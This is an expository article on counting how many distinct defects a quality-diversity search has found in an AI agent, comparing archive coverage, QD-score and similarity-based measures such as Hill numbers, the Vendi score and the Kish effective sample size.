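# Measuring how many different failures a search has found in an AI agent

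## Failures, defects and the archive that stores them

Testers usually look for an AI agent's weaknesses by running it in many different simulated situations and recording the ones in which it goes wrong. A search program can do most of this work, using the results of earlier runs to choose the next situations, and it can collect thousands of failures. Such a large collection is hard to interpret, because a robot that crashes in a thousand slightly different places may have many problems or only one. Researchers have proposed several measures of how varied a collection of failures is, but all of them raise the question of whether a high value means many different problems or many variants of the same one.

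### Agents, scenarios and test oracles

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The action changes the surroundings, and a new observation follows. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Many agents in this literature learned their policy by reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode as ending when the agent completes the task, fails, or runs out of time.

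The tester controls the scenario, which is the environment's settings at the start of a run. In the car-parking task that Xu and colleagues use, a scenario is a list of 24 numbers that set the target slot, the car's starting position and which other slots are full. For a simulated humanoid, it is a list of 47 numbers that set the starting state of the joints.

The agent's policy stays fixed during testing, and only the scenarios change. If the simulator also has no randomness, each scenario produces exactly one run. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) assumes this. A follow-up, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues), drops this assumption and also covers random runs, where the same scenario can end well one time and badly the next.

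A search needs a rule for deciding which runs count as failures. Software testers call this rule the test oracle, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. For simulated agents the rule is often short. Mazouni and colleagues used three standard practice environments. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft fails if it crashes or drifts out of view. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot fails if its body hits the ground. In Taxi, a cab fails if it drives into a wall or does something illegal, such as dropping off a passenger it never picked up. A cab that circled forever without hitting anything would therefore pass. Barr and colleagues point out that many oracles are partial in this way, and that when there is no automatic rule, a person has to judge every run.

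### The event and its cause

Engineers distinguished failures from their causes long before anyone tested learned policies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error in the system's state leads to the failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because a test shows the failure, but someone has to infer the cause. A fault can also be dormant, producing no error until the right conditions occur.

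Later authors use these words loosely. Mazouni and colleagues call each failing scenario a "fault", whereas *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026), a paper on image classifiers, uses the word only for a distinct root cause. Here, a failure is one run in which the agent breaks its task specification. A defect is the shared cause of a set of failures, which one fix would remove.

The one-fix criterion comes from testing ordinary software. Fuzzers are programs that feed another program altered inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) defines two crashing inputs as revealing the same bug if a single repair stops both crashes. For example, a check on input length stops every crash caused by an input that is too long, so those crashes all count as one bug. The repair has to be minimal, because a patch that rewrote half the program would make all the crashes count as one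 bug. Even with this condition, the paper calls what counts as a distinct bug "a subjective question with no easy answer".

The question is harder for a learned policy, which is typically a neural network with no faulty line of code for an engineer to patch. The closest equivalent to a fix is more training, but training on one kind of situation can change behaviour in others.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of a bug for one class of problems. When a run reaches an unsafe state, the policy has a bug if a different policy could have guaranteed safety from the same starting point. A policy that accelerates a car towards a wall has a bug, but one whose car is hit by an object does not if no policy could have ruled that out. Every earlier state from which safety could still have been guaranteed is also a bug,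 including the corner the car turned 27 steps before. To identify the decision responsible, the paper defines a fault as an action that takes the agent from a state where some policy could guarantee safety to one where none can. A run can contain several faults, because the agent may return by luck to a state where safety can be guaranteed and then commit another.

This definition is precise, but a fault in this sense is narrower than a defect. A car that brakes late at forty corners may have forty such faults, but it has only one defect if one round of training fixes them all.

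The same mismatch appears in agents built on language models, which edit code or do office tasks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a report is missing. The computation may have been too hard for the agent, or the agent may have finished it but stopped before saving the file. These errors need different fixes even though the outcome is the same. Conversely, an agent that forgets to export a spreadsheet in one task and a database result in another may be making the same mistake twice. Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent configurations and produced 536 descriptions of shared errors. They recorded each error separately when a run contained several, so their unit differs slightly from a failing run.

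### How a search fills an archive

A search that looks only for the worst failure tends to return many versions of the same one. Quality-diversity search addresses this problem. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as a family of methods for finding solutions that are individually high-performing and collectively diverse. Most of the work on agents starts from the MAP-Elites algorithm, which Mouret and Clune set out in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

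In one illustration of MAP-Elites, an engineer wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The algorithm keeps a grid with height along one side and weight along the other, and each box holds the fastest robot found so far of that height and weight. The grid is called the archive, each box is a cell, and the robot in a cell is its elite.

Agent testing turns this arrangement round. The robot designs varied in the original example; now the policy is fixed and the search varies the scenarios. In the Lunar Lander experiment of Mazouni and colleagues, the loop runs like this:

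1. Generate a scenario. Here it is a pair of numbers, each between −1000 and 1000, that set the initial push on the spacecraft. The first 1,000 scenarios are random. After that, the algorithm picks an elite from the archive and changes its numbers slightly.
2. Run the agent in that scenario and store the oracle's verdict.
3. Compute the quality score, which is the total reward the agent collected. Lower is better, because the search wants the agent to do badly.
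4. Compute the behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what the agent did. Here they are the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. They select one cell in a grid of 50 by 50.
5. If the cell is empty, keep the run. If it already has an elite, keep whichever run has the lower reward and discard the other.

The loop stops after 5,000 runs. The grid has 2,500 cells, so at least half of the runs are not in the final archive.

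Mazouni and colleagues chose reward as the score because the oracle's verdict is only a yes or a no, which doesn't indicate whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Reward gives some indication of this, but it can disagree with the verdict. A clumsy landing that the oracle accepts may well have the lowest reward in its cell and so become the elite. In principle it could even replace a crash that had collected more reward on the way down. A filled cell therefore doesn't always contain a failure, so testers count the cells that do by filtering the archive with the stored verdicts.

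Other scores and descriptors are possible. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They varied object positions, lighting, colours and the camera, ran each scenario four times, and scored it by the share of runs that failed. They set the score to zero if all four runs failed, because they wanted scenarios that the policy could sometimes solve. Their descriptor came from the policy network's internal activations at the start of the run, compressed to two numbers. Scenarios in different cells of that archive therefore produce different activations, but the robot may fail in the same way in them.

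A search can also look for variety without a grid. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) gives each scenario two scores, one for how likely it is to make the agent fail and one for how much it differs from the scenarios already selected. The second score measures variety in the inputs, regardless of what the agent does with them.

If an archive uses a grid, a person chooses how many cells it has. Mouret and Clune let the user set the cell size according to preference and computing budget. Doubling the number of divisions on both axes of a two-dimensional grid quadruples the number of cells without making the agent better or worse. Some cells may never be filled, either because no scenario leads to them or because the search missed one that does, and an empty cell looks the same in both cases.

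### Four possible counts

In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries boxes between shelves, and the oracle reports a failure whenever the robot hits something. The testers vary the layout of obstacles. Their archive has 100 cells, ten bands of average speed by ten bands of distance from the planned route, and they also log every failing run. They find 40 failures, which fall in 24 cells. In 30 of the failures, the robot brakes too late. In the other 10, it does not detect the obstacle because the obstacle is low. The example supplies these causes, but real testers would have to work them out from the 40 runs.

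| What the testers count | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Failing runs | 40 |
| Cells with at least one failing run | 24 |
| Clusters (groups of similar failures that an algorithm forms) | Depends on the algorithm and its settings |
| Defects | 2 |

Reading the 24 cells as 24 separate problems is over-counting, which means reporting one defect as several. Under-counting, or reporting several defects as one, is just as easy. It happens if the log is sorted by outcome, because all 40 entries are recorded as collisions. The two errors can also cancel out. A clustering algorithm might split the late-braking failures into two groups and put the low-obstacle failures in one of them, which gives the correct total of two although neither group is right.

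An example in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* shows how changing one setting can make a tool count one bug as two or merge different bugs. In a small program, a formatting function damages a piece of text, and the program crashes a little later, when another function tries to print it. Two different parts of the program call the formatting function. If a tool tells crashes apart by the last five function calls before the crash, it counts two bugs, because those calls include the two different callers. With the last three calls, it correctly counts one. With the last two, it would also merge this bug with any other that damages the text before the same final calls. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software built into devices, documents both kinds of mistake in the rules such tools use.

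### What hangs on the difference

Repair is the most immediate concern. If the warehouse robot's developers fix the late braking, 30 of the 40 failures disappear, so a list of 24 problems would have led them to greatly overestimate the work ahead. Under-counting may do more damage. Developers who believe the robot has a single collision problem could train it to brake earlier, see three quarters of the failures disappear, and blame the remaining ten on incomplete training. More braking practice would not fix those ten, because they happen when the robot cannot see the obstacle.

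Which search method looks best also depends on how failures are counted. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues call comparisons by failure rate "highly misleading", because many inputs may fail for the same reason. On one program, the fuzzer AFLFast found many more supposedly unique crashes than its rival AFL, a statistically significant difference, but only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that fell just short of significance. Some searches on agents start from failures recorded during training, so they can also inflate their scores by returning those same failures. Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures, then group them by behaviour to check whether they are small perturbations of each other.

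Even when an archive is nearly full, testers may not know about the agent's worst failure. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that grade steps of reasoning, but this part of its argument applies to archives in general. It proves that the fraction of cells covered and repaired cannot, by itself, limit how bad the worst remaining cell is, since the one cell the search missed may be the worst of all. That fraction can limit the share of cells that remain bad. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, Shihab and Afrin repaired every cell that the search had reached. The severity of the worst remaining cell was about 0.95 of the original maximum at both 55% and 82% coverage, and 0.62 at 96% coverage.

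Shihab and Afrin note that storing one run in a cell does not establish that it is the worst the cell contains. The grid also cannot reveal defects that depend on conditions the scenarios never vary. If the warehouse robot also skids on wet floors, and every simulated floor was dry, that third defect is dormant in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues, and filling all 100 cells would not have revealed it.

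## What archive coverage and QD-score compute

Archive coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number of available cells. The number of available cells is harder to determine than the number filled, because some cells may be impossible to fill. Researchers have handled this in different ways.

Mouret and Clune calculate coverage by dividing the number of cells a run fills by the number that could be filled. They did not know the second number for any of their experiments, so they used the number of cells filled by at least one run of any algorithm in the comparison. An algorithm's coverage can therefore fall when another algorithm is added. Suppose one run fills 60 cells and all the runs together fill 80, so that run's coverage is 75%. If a new algorithm fills 20 more cells, the same run's coverage drops to 60%.

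Later papers define coverage more simply. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) divides the number of filled cells by the total number of cells in the archive. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (Flageat, Allard and colleagues, 2022) reports the number of filled cells as coverage, without dividing. Suppose the warehouse robot's archive has 54 filled cells out of 100, and 20 of the 100 combinations of speed and distance are physically impossible. Its coverage is then 54% by the first of these definitions, 54 by the second, and 68% if only the 80 possible cells are counted in the total.

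Failure coverage leaves out the cells that contain only safe runs:

failure coverage = cells with at least one failing run ÷ all cells

For the warehouse robot, this is 24 ÷ 100, or 24%. Testers can count the failing cells from a log of every run or from the archive, filtered by the oracle's verdicts. The log can give a higher count, because a safe run may have replaced a crash in the archive.

### QD-score

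Coverage ignores how good or bad the run in each cell is. QD-score adds this information. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it for a grid of t cells as

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

where Qᵢ is the highest quality found in cell i, and an empty cell counts as 0. They credit the measure to an earlier conference paper, *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015). They also note its similarity to the "global reliability" of Mouret and Clune, which divides each elite's quality by the best quality any run has found in that cell, and then averages over the fillable cells. Under global reliability, a cell where only mediocre results are possible can still earn full marks.

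An experiment by Pugh, Soros and Stanley shows how far coverage and QD-score can diverge. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The descriptor recorded which of four directions the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot that reached the goal earned the maximum quality of 1,000, so a perfect archive would have a QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs of MAP-Elites scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though they had filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots that never left the same dead-end area around the starting point. These robots landed in different cells only because they faced different directions at different times.

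Qualities can be negative, as rewards often are, so researchers usually add a constant to each one before summing them. The size of the constant can change which archive scores higher. Suppose one archive has 20 elites with an average quality of 0.3 and another has 10 with an average of 0.7. Their QD-scores are 6 and 7, but adding 0.2 to every quality changes the scores to 10 and 9. A larger constant gives more weight to the number of filled cells. Flageat and colleagues rescale qualities to run from 0 to 1, which means that algorithms must all use the same minimum and maximum to be compared.

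In a search for failures, "quality" means how badly the agent did, and safe runs usually score above zero too. Suppose the testers score the warehouse robot's runs from 0 (perfect) to 10 (worst). The 24 failing cells hold crashes with an average score of 8, and 30 other cells hold safe runs with an average score of 3. The QD-score is 192 + 90 = 282. If the search fills 20 more cells with safe runs that score 3, the QD-score rises by 21% to 342, even though the search has found no new failures.

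The remedy is to add up only the scores of elites that the oracle marked as failures, which gives 192 before and after. The filtered score can still rise when a worse crash replaces a milder one in the same cell, but this raises severity without changing the number of failing cells. Without the filter, the score can rise even as failures disappear, because a safe run that scores 6 will replace a crash that scored 5.

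### The archive profile

A single QD-score mixes breadth with quality. To separate them, Flageat and colleagues plot an archive profile, a curve that earlier researchers had also used:

profile(q) = number of elites with quality of at least q

At the lowest threshold, every elite qualifies, so the curve starts at the number of filled cells. It falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero just past the quality of the best elite.

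The area under this curve is proportional to the QD-score. An elite with quality f counts towards the profile at every threshold from the minimum, m, up to f, so it adds a strip of height 1 and width f − m to the area. The total area is the sum of f − m over all elites, which is the rescaled QD-score multiplied by the range of possible qualities.

Very different curves can enclose the same area, as in these two invented archives:

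| | Archive X | Archive Y |
|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 60 | 15 |
| Quality of every elite | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| QD-score | 12 | 12 |
| Elites with quality of at least 0.5 | 0 | 15 |

If a run counts as a failure when its quality reaches 0.5, archive X contains no failures and archive Y contains 15. The number of failing cells in an archive is the height of its profile at the failure threshold. This holds only if the oracle uses a cut-off on the same score, unlike the oracle in the Lunar Lander experiment of Mazouni and colleagues.

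*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) also plots the share of cells above each threshold, and its results include a case where this helps. In one task, algorithms searched for generated face images that matched a text description but varied in hair and eye colour. Two algorithms covered almost the same share of the archive, 25.7% and 26.2%, but had QD-scores of 16.5 and 19.0. These scores are averages over all cells. Dividing them by coverage gives the average quality of the elites, about 64 and 72 out of 100, so nearly all of the second algorithm's lead came from better images.

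### Why cells do not count defects

Picture a two-number descriptor space as a square with sides of length 1, and suppose that one defect causes failures throughout a region of area A. A grid with r bins per axis has r² cells, each with an area of 1/r². If the search finds a failure everywhere it can, the number of failing cells is about

A ÷ (1/r²) = A × r²

With A = 0.1, that is 10 cells on a 10 by 10 grid and 250 cells on a 50 by 50 grid, even though the agent has only one defect in both cases. Mazouni and colleagues used the 50 by 50 resolution for Lunar Lander.

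The formula is an approximation, because a region also partly covers the cells along its edge. A square region with an area of 0.1 touches between 16 and 25 cells of the coarse grid, depending on where it lies, and between 256 and 289 cells of the fine grid. If the search finds failures in those partly covered cells, the over-counting is worse than the formula predicts, especially on coarse grids.

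With d descriptor numbers, the count is about A × rᵈ, so it grows faster when d is larger. The archives in the benchmark of Flageat and colleagues range from 625 cells (four numbers with five bins each) to 15,625 (six numbers with five bins each). A defect that filled a tenth of the descriptor space would produce roughly 60 failing cells in the smallest archive and 1,560 in the largest.

Reporting a percentage removes most of the dependence on r, since dividing A × r² by r² leaves A. But A is an area, so a failure coverage of about 10% can come from one defect that fills a tenth of the space or from ten separate defects that each fill a hundredth.

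The number of failing cells also can't exceed the number of recorded failures, which is 40 for the warehouse robot. Its testers would report one failing cell on a grid with a single cell, and 40 on a grid so fine that no two failures share a cell. Their figure of 24 depends on the grid they chose.

Grids can also under-count, because each cell keeps only one elite. If two defects both cause failures in a cell, only the failure with the worse score stays in the archive. Suppose the robot's late-braking failures fall in 18 cells and its low-obstacle failures in 8, with two cells containing both. That gives the 24 failing cells, and in two of them the archive has discarded the evidence of one defect. If all ten low-obstacle collisions happened at speeds and distances where late braking also causes worse crashes, the archive would hold no low-obstacle failures.

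A finer grid helps only if the two kinds of failure differ in speed or distance. Adding the obstacle's height to the descriptor would separate them, but the testers would first have to suspect that height mattered.

Some algorithms store more than one run per cell. Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested a version of MAP-Elites with a second slot, where a new run that scores worse than the elite has a 30% chance of being saved. This makes the archive more likely to keep a run that shows a second defect, but the slot may just as easily hold another example of the first. Logging every failing run is a simpler safeguard.

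The number of defects can therefore be higher or lower than the number of failing cells. The cell count gives a minimum only if we assume a limit on how many cells one defect's failures can cover. If that limit is k, c failing cells require at least c ÷ k defects. For the warehouse robot, k = 12 would imply at least two defects, and k = 24 at least one. Testers rarely know k, because finding it means working out which failures share a cause.

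The same gap exists outside agent testing. *Loreley* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that keeps an archive of versions of a software project and assigns each version to a cell using a descriptor, a set of numbers computed from its code. Chen treats the descriptor as "a search coordinate" and warns that it can separate two versions without distinguishing what makes each useful for later edits.

### How resolution can change a ranking

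Changing the grid can change how algorithms rank, because it doesn't multiply every algorithm's count by the same factor. An appendix by Fontaine and Nikolaidis shows this by comparing three algorithms on a mathematical test problem with 1,000 variables. Standard MAP-Elites makes small random changes to one elite. MAP-Elites (line) also moves the elite along the line that joins it to another. CMA-ME learns from its recent attempts which kinds of changes tend to improve the archive, and makes more of them.

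Their main experiments used a 100 by 100 grid, and MAP-Elites (line) won easily. The paper that introduced CMA-ME had reported the opposite order on a 500 by 500 grid, with fewer variables and a longer search. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore repeated their experiment on the finer grid. The filled-cell counts below are calculated from their coverage percentages.

| Algorithm | Coverage, 100 × 100 | Filled cells | Coverage, 500 × 500 | Filled cells |
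|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.17% | 117 | 2.86% | 7,150 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 14.32% | 1,432 | 5.82% | 14,550 |
| CMA-ME | 1.21% | 121 | 7.74% | 19,350 |

CMA-ME went from far behind MAP-Elites (line) to clearly ahead of it, and the order of their QD-scores reversed too. Mixing counts with percentages can mislead, because on the finer grid MAP-Elites (line) filled ten times as many cells while its coverage fell by more than half.

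The reason is that CMA-ME restarts from a randomly chosen elite whenever a whole batch of attempts fails to improve the archive. On a coarse grid, small steps keep landing in cells that are already full, so it restarts constantly and never learns much. On the fine grid, the same steps reach new cells. The resolution therefore changed the search as well as the scoring, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scoring the same finished collections on two different grids. A tester choosing a search method still faces much the same practical problem, because a published ranking may hold only near the resolution used to produce it.

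### Noisy runs and corrected scores

The description so far assumes that a scenario always gives the same result. If the simulator has randomness, a run gives only one sample of the scenario's possible scores and descriptors, and the archive's rules favour lucky samples. A run that lands in an empty cell by chance fills it, even if the next ten runs of the same scenario would land elsewhere. A run with an unusually high score becomes the elite and is hard to replace, because later runs have to beat a score that the scenario seldom reaches.

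Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call the result an "illusory" archive. The standard correction has four steps:

1. Rerun every elite many times.
2. Average its scores and its descriptors.
3. Place it in a new, empty archive according to those averages, keeping the best elite in each cell as usual.
4. Compute coverage and QD-score from the new archive.

The loss is the share of the original value that disappears. Flageat and colleagues measured it for controllers that steered a simulated four-legged robot to different places, rerunning each elite 50 times. MAP-Elites and a close variant lost up to 80% of both their coverage and their QD-score. At an 80% loss, an archive that appeared to fill 5,000 cells would fill only about 1,000. Random search found far fewer solutions but had a smaller loss. Flageat and colleagues attribute this to random search having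 no mechanism that favours lucky results.

Rerunning candidates during the search can help, although it leaves fewer runs for exploring. Grillotti and colleagues compared standard MAP-Elites with a version that ran every candidate 32 times, giving both the same total number of runs. On a similar four-legged robot task, the corrected QD-score was 118 for standard MAP-Elites and 307 for the version with reruns. On a robot-arm task, the scores were much closer, at 506 and 534 respectively.

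Both studies reran controllers. Applying the same procedure to a fixed agent would mean rerunning scenarios, and averaging the results of those runs can mislead. If a car swerves left in half of its runs and right in the other half, its average position is in the middle of the road, where it never was. Similarly, a scenario that causes a crash once in 50 runs may have a safe average score, so a failure count based on averages would miss a real crash. Storing the share of runs that failed, as Zhao and colleagues did with their four runs per scenario, avoids the second problem.

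Correction also requires many runs. Grillotti and colleagues used a grid of 1,024 cells and reran each elite 1,024 times for their measurements, so checking one full archive would take more than a million runs.

### Archives without a grid

Some quality-diversity algorithms don't use a grid. They keep a new solution if it is at least a set distance from everything already stored, or if it beats its close neighbours. Because such an archive has no cells to count, researchers project it onto a grid to compare it with a grid-based one. They place every stored solution in the cell that matches its descriptor, keep the best in each cell, and then compute the usual measures.

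The choice of grid can favour one algorithm over another. MAP-Elites stores one elite per cell of its own grid, so every elite counts when it is scored on that grid. On a different grid, some of those elites share a cell and only one counts. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores every algorithm on a grid with randomly placed cells, separate from the one MAP-Elites uses to search. The paper also reports MAP-Elites' score on its own grid, but treats it as an optimistic upper bound.

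Projection can also lose solutions, because two failures may be far enough apart for a gridless archive to keep both, yet fall in one cell of the scoring grid. In two standard robot tasks, the gridless method of Janmohamed and Cully had lower coverage than its grid-based counterpart. They suspect that projection caused some of the empty cells, and that their method also had trouble keeping solutions near the edges of the descriptor space.

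A grid also needs limits, and its designers may not know how far an agent can go. Janmohamed and Cully studied a four-legged robot whose descriptor was its final position, and estimated that it could get about 60 units from the start along each axis. They ran the grid-based search with limits of 20, 60 and 80 units and scored all three versions on a common grid. Coverage was lower with limits of 20 and 80 than with 60, and the search limited to 20 failed to explore the outer area. Limits that are too wide also distort the coverage percentage when it is measured on the search's own grid. If the robot could reach every point within 60 units along each axis but none beyond, a search that reached all of them would fill only about 56% of a grid that extended to 80.

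The problem is extreme when a descriptor contains many numbers. In one maze task, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe a robot by its position at 30 moments, which takes 60 numbers. Even two bins per number would produce about 10¹⁸ cells. Most would be impossible to fill because the robot cannot jump across the maze between one moment and the next, so the percentage of cells filled would be meaningless.

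Any list of runs can be projected onto an archive, even if the method that produced it didn't use one. Mouret and Clune did this for random sampling in 2015 by recording every candidate and keeping the best one in each cell. Testers can do the same with a log of failures, which lets them compare random testing and an elaborate search on the same scale.

### What the measures do well

Coverage and QD-score take little computation. Assigning a run to a cell takes one lookup, and then coverage needs only a count and QD-score only a sum. Measures that compare runs directly take far more computation because 5,000 runs form about 12.5 million pairs. One example is the Vendi score, which turns similarities into an effective number of different items. On noisy systems, the reruns take much more computation than the scores themselves, but almost any measure would require them.

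These measures also capture breadth that a plain count of failures misses. Two searches might each find 40 collisions for the warehouse robot, but the first search's collisions all happen at the same speed and distance from the route, so they fall in one cell, while the second's fall in 24. The failure counts are equal, although the second search gives the developers a much better picture of when the robot crashes. Finding the same crash again does not increase failure coverage.

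When two searches use the same fixed grid and the same number of runs, the comparison is fair in that both are scored on the same cells. It still measures how much of the descriptor space each search reached, so a search that thoroughly maps one widespread defect will score higher than one that finds three narrow defects.

Failure coverage also weights every cell equally. Pugh, Soros and Stanley state that quality-diversity search assumes all parts of the behaviour space are equally important. That suits a researcher who wants a varied set of robot gaits, but a warehouse manager would probably care more about collisions at full speed than gentle bumps. QD-score can reflect this preference if the quality score measures severity.

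Other testers can use a published coverage figure only if they can rebuild the grid behind it. They need the descriptor, its limits, the number of bins, the denominator and the number of runs. For QD-score, they also need to know the shift applied to the qualities and whether the total includes safe runs.

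## Counts that discount similarity, and estimates of failures not yet found

A grid can count two almost identical crashes as two if a cell boundary runs between them. Other measures compare failures directly with each other and need no grid. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that such measures can depend on. Variety is the number of kinds in a collection, balance is how evenly the items divide among those kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ from each other. The number of defects is a measure of variety, but most measures also depend on balance or disparity.

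### Distances between failures

One simple measure is the mean nearest-neighbour distance. Testers find the distance from each failure to the most similar other failure, then average these distances. The distance can be between behaviour descriptors, as in novelty search. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes novelty search as seeking new behaviour directly.

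A low mean nearest-neighbour distance suggests near-duplicates, but the measure ignores everything except each failure's closest match. The mean would be zero whether the warehouse robot's log held 20 very different crashes, each recorded twice, or 40 copies of one crash.

Mean pairwise distance uses every pair, but it can reward duplicates. Suppose 40 failures lie on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are evenly spaced, their mean pairwise distance is 0.35. If 20 lie at 0 and 20 at 1, it rises to 0.51, although there are now only two distinct failures. Mironov and Prokhorenkova, in *Measuring Diversity* (2024), set three requirements that exclude measures like this:

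- Monotonicity: the score rises when items move further apart.
- Uniqueness: the score rises when a new item replaces a duplicate.
- Continuity: the score has no sudden jumps.

Mean pairwise distance fails the uniqueness requirement. Mean nearest-neighbour distance fails monotonicity, because moving two tight groups of crashes further apart doesn't change any crash's distance to its nearest neighbour. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) restates the requirements formally for tables of distances.

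Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on artificial points and on Wikipedia texts. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one of variety, balance or disparity changed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used of the 21, but several others did better on all three properties. Graph entropy, which links the items into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. The tests indicate how the measures behave, but they did not include agent failures, so they don't show how well the measures count defects.

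### Entropy and effective numbers

If testers have already sorted the failures into groups, they can measure diversity from the groups' shares. The warehouse robot's 30 late-braking and 10 low-obstacle failures give shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Two standard measures are

Shannon entropy = −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375

The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two failures picked at random, with replacement, come from different groups.

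Neither number is a count, so both are easy to misread. The Gini-Simpson index is 0.99 for 100 equally common groups and 0.995 for 200, so doubling the number of groups barely changes it. *How to partition diversity* (2014), an ecology paper, endorses the argument that diversity measures should always be effective numbers. An effective number is the number of equally common, completely different items that would give the same diversity value. The entropy of 0.56 corresponds to e^0.56 ≈ 1.75 groups, and the Gini-Simpson index of 0.375 to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 1.6 groups.

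Both results belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. As Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, explain, a setting called the order, q, controls how much weight rare groups receive. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

Hill number of order q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

At orders 1 and infinity, the formula needs a limit. The robot's two groups give these values:

| Order | Effective number | Treatment of rare groups |
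|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Every group counts fully |
| 1 (from Shannon entropy) | 1.75 | Each group counts in proportion to its share |
| 2 (from Gini-Simpson) | 1.6 | Common groups count for more |
| Infinity | 1.33 | Only the largest group matters |

Order 0 is the natural choice for planning repairs, because the low-obstacle defect needs its own fix whether it caused ten failures or one. The higher orders also measure how evenly the logged failures are split between kinds, which depends partly on the search. If the search had spent more time on low obstacles and found 20 failures of each kind, the effective number would be 2 at every order, even though the robot had not changed.

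### The Vendi score

Hill numbers require someone to sort the failures into groups first. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, starts from the similarity of each pair instead. For the warehouse robot, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function, which gives 1 for identical failures and 0 for wholly different ones.
2. Apply it to every pair of failures. The results fill a matrix, here a table of 40 rows and 40 columns.
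3. Divide every entry by 40 and compute the matrix's eigenvalues. These are 40 numbers that reflect how much the rows repeat each other. If there is a lot of repetition, a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are near zero.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were group shares, compute their Shannon entropy, and take the exponential.

If the eigenvalues are λ₁ to λₙ, the result is

Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

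Step 4 makes sense because the eigenvalues add up to 1 and none is negative. This holds only if the similarity function is positive semidefinite, a condition that some plausible rules for comparing failures may not meet.

Suppose the similarity is 1 between failures with the same cause and 0 between failures with different causes. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that the non-zero eigenvalues then equal the group shares. The robot's eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25 and 38 zeros, so its Vendi score is 1.75, the same as the Hill number of order 1. Pasarkar and Dieng also define Vendi scores of other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the general formula.

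The time needed to calculate the score exactly grows with the cube of the number of failures, so twice as many failures take about eight times as long. For large collections, testers can compute the score on a random subset, or use a similarity function built from a short list of features, which makes the exact calculation much faster.

*VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to the variety of skills that an agent learns. In 2026, *Beyond Reward Maximization* introduced the Temporal Vendi Score, which compares trajectories, the sequences of states that an agent passes through, and takes the order of the states into account. If order were ignored, a robot that visits shelf A and then shelf B could look identical to one that visits B first. In simple environments where the researchers controlled how many ways there were to solve a problem, the Temporal Vendi Score ranked diversity more reliably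 than standard measures. Those tests counted ways to succeed, and the result may not carry over to defects, because two failing trajectories can look very different and still have the same cause.

### The Kish effective sample size

Survey statisticians use the Kish effective sample size to measure how much information a weighted sample contains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how much it costs to get past language models' safeguards, extends this measure with a similarity matrix so that ten variants of one attack do not count as ten separate weaknesses.

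Each item i has a weight wᵢ, and each pair has a similarity rᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The effective size is

N = (sum of all wᵢ)² ÷ (sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × rᵢⱼ over all pairs)

The sum in the denominator includes each item paired with itself. For the warehouse robot, with equal weights and the same all-or-nothing similarity as before, the numerator is 40² = 1,600. The denominator is 30² + 10² = 1,000, so N is 1.6. If every failure were completely different from the others, N would be 40. Timm and colleagues call the ratio of these two values the redundancy factor, which here is 40 ÷ 1.6 = 25.

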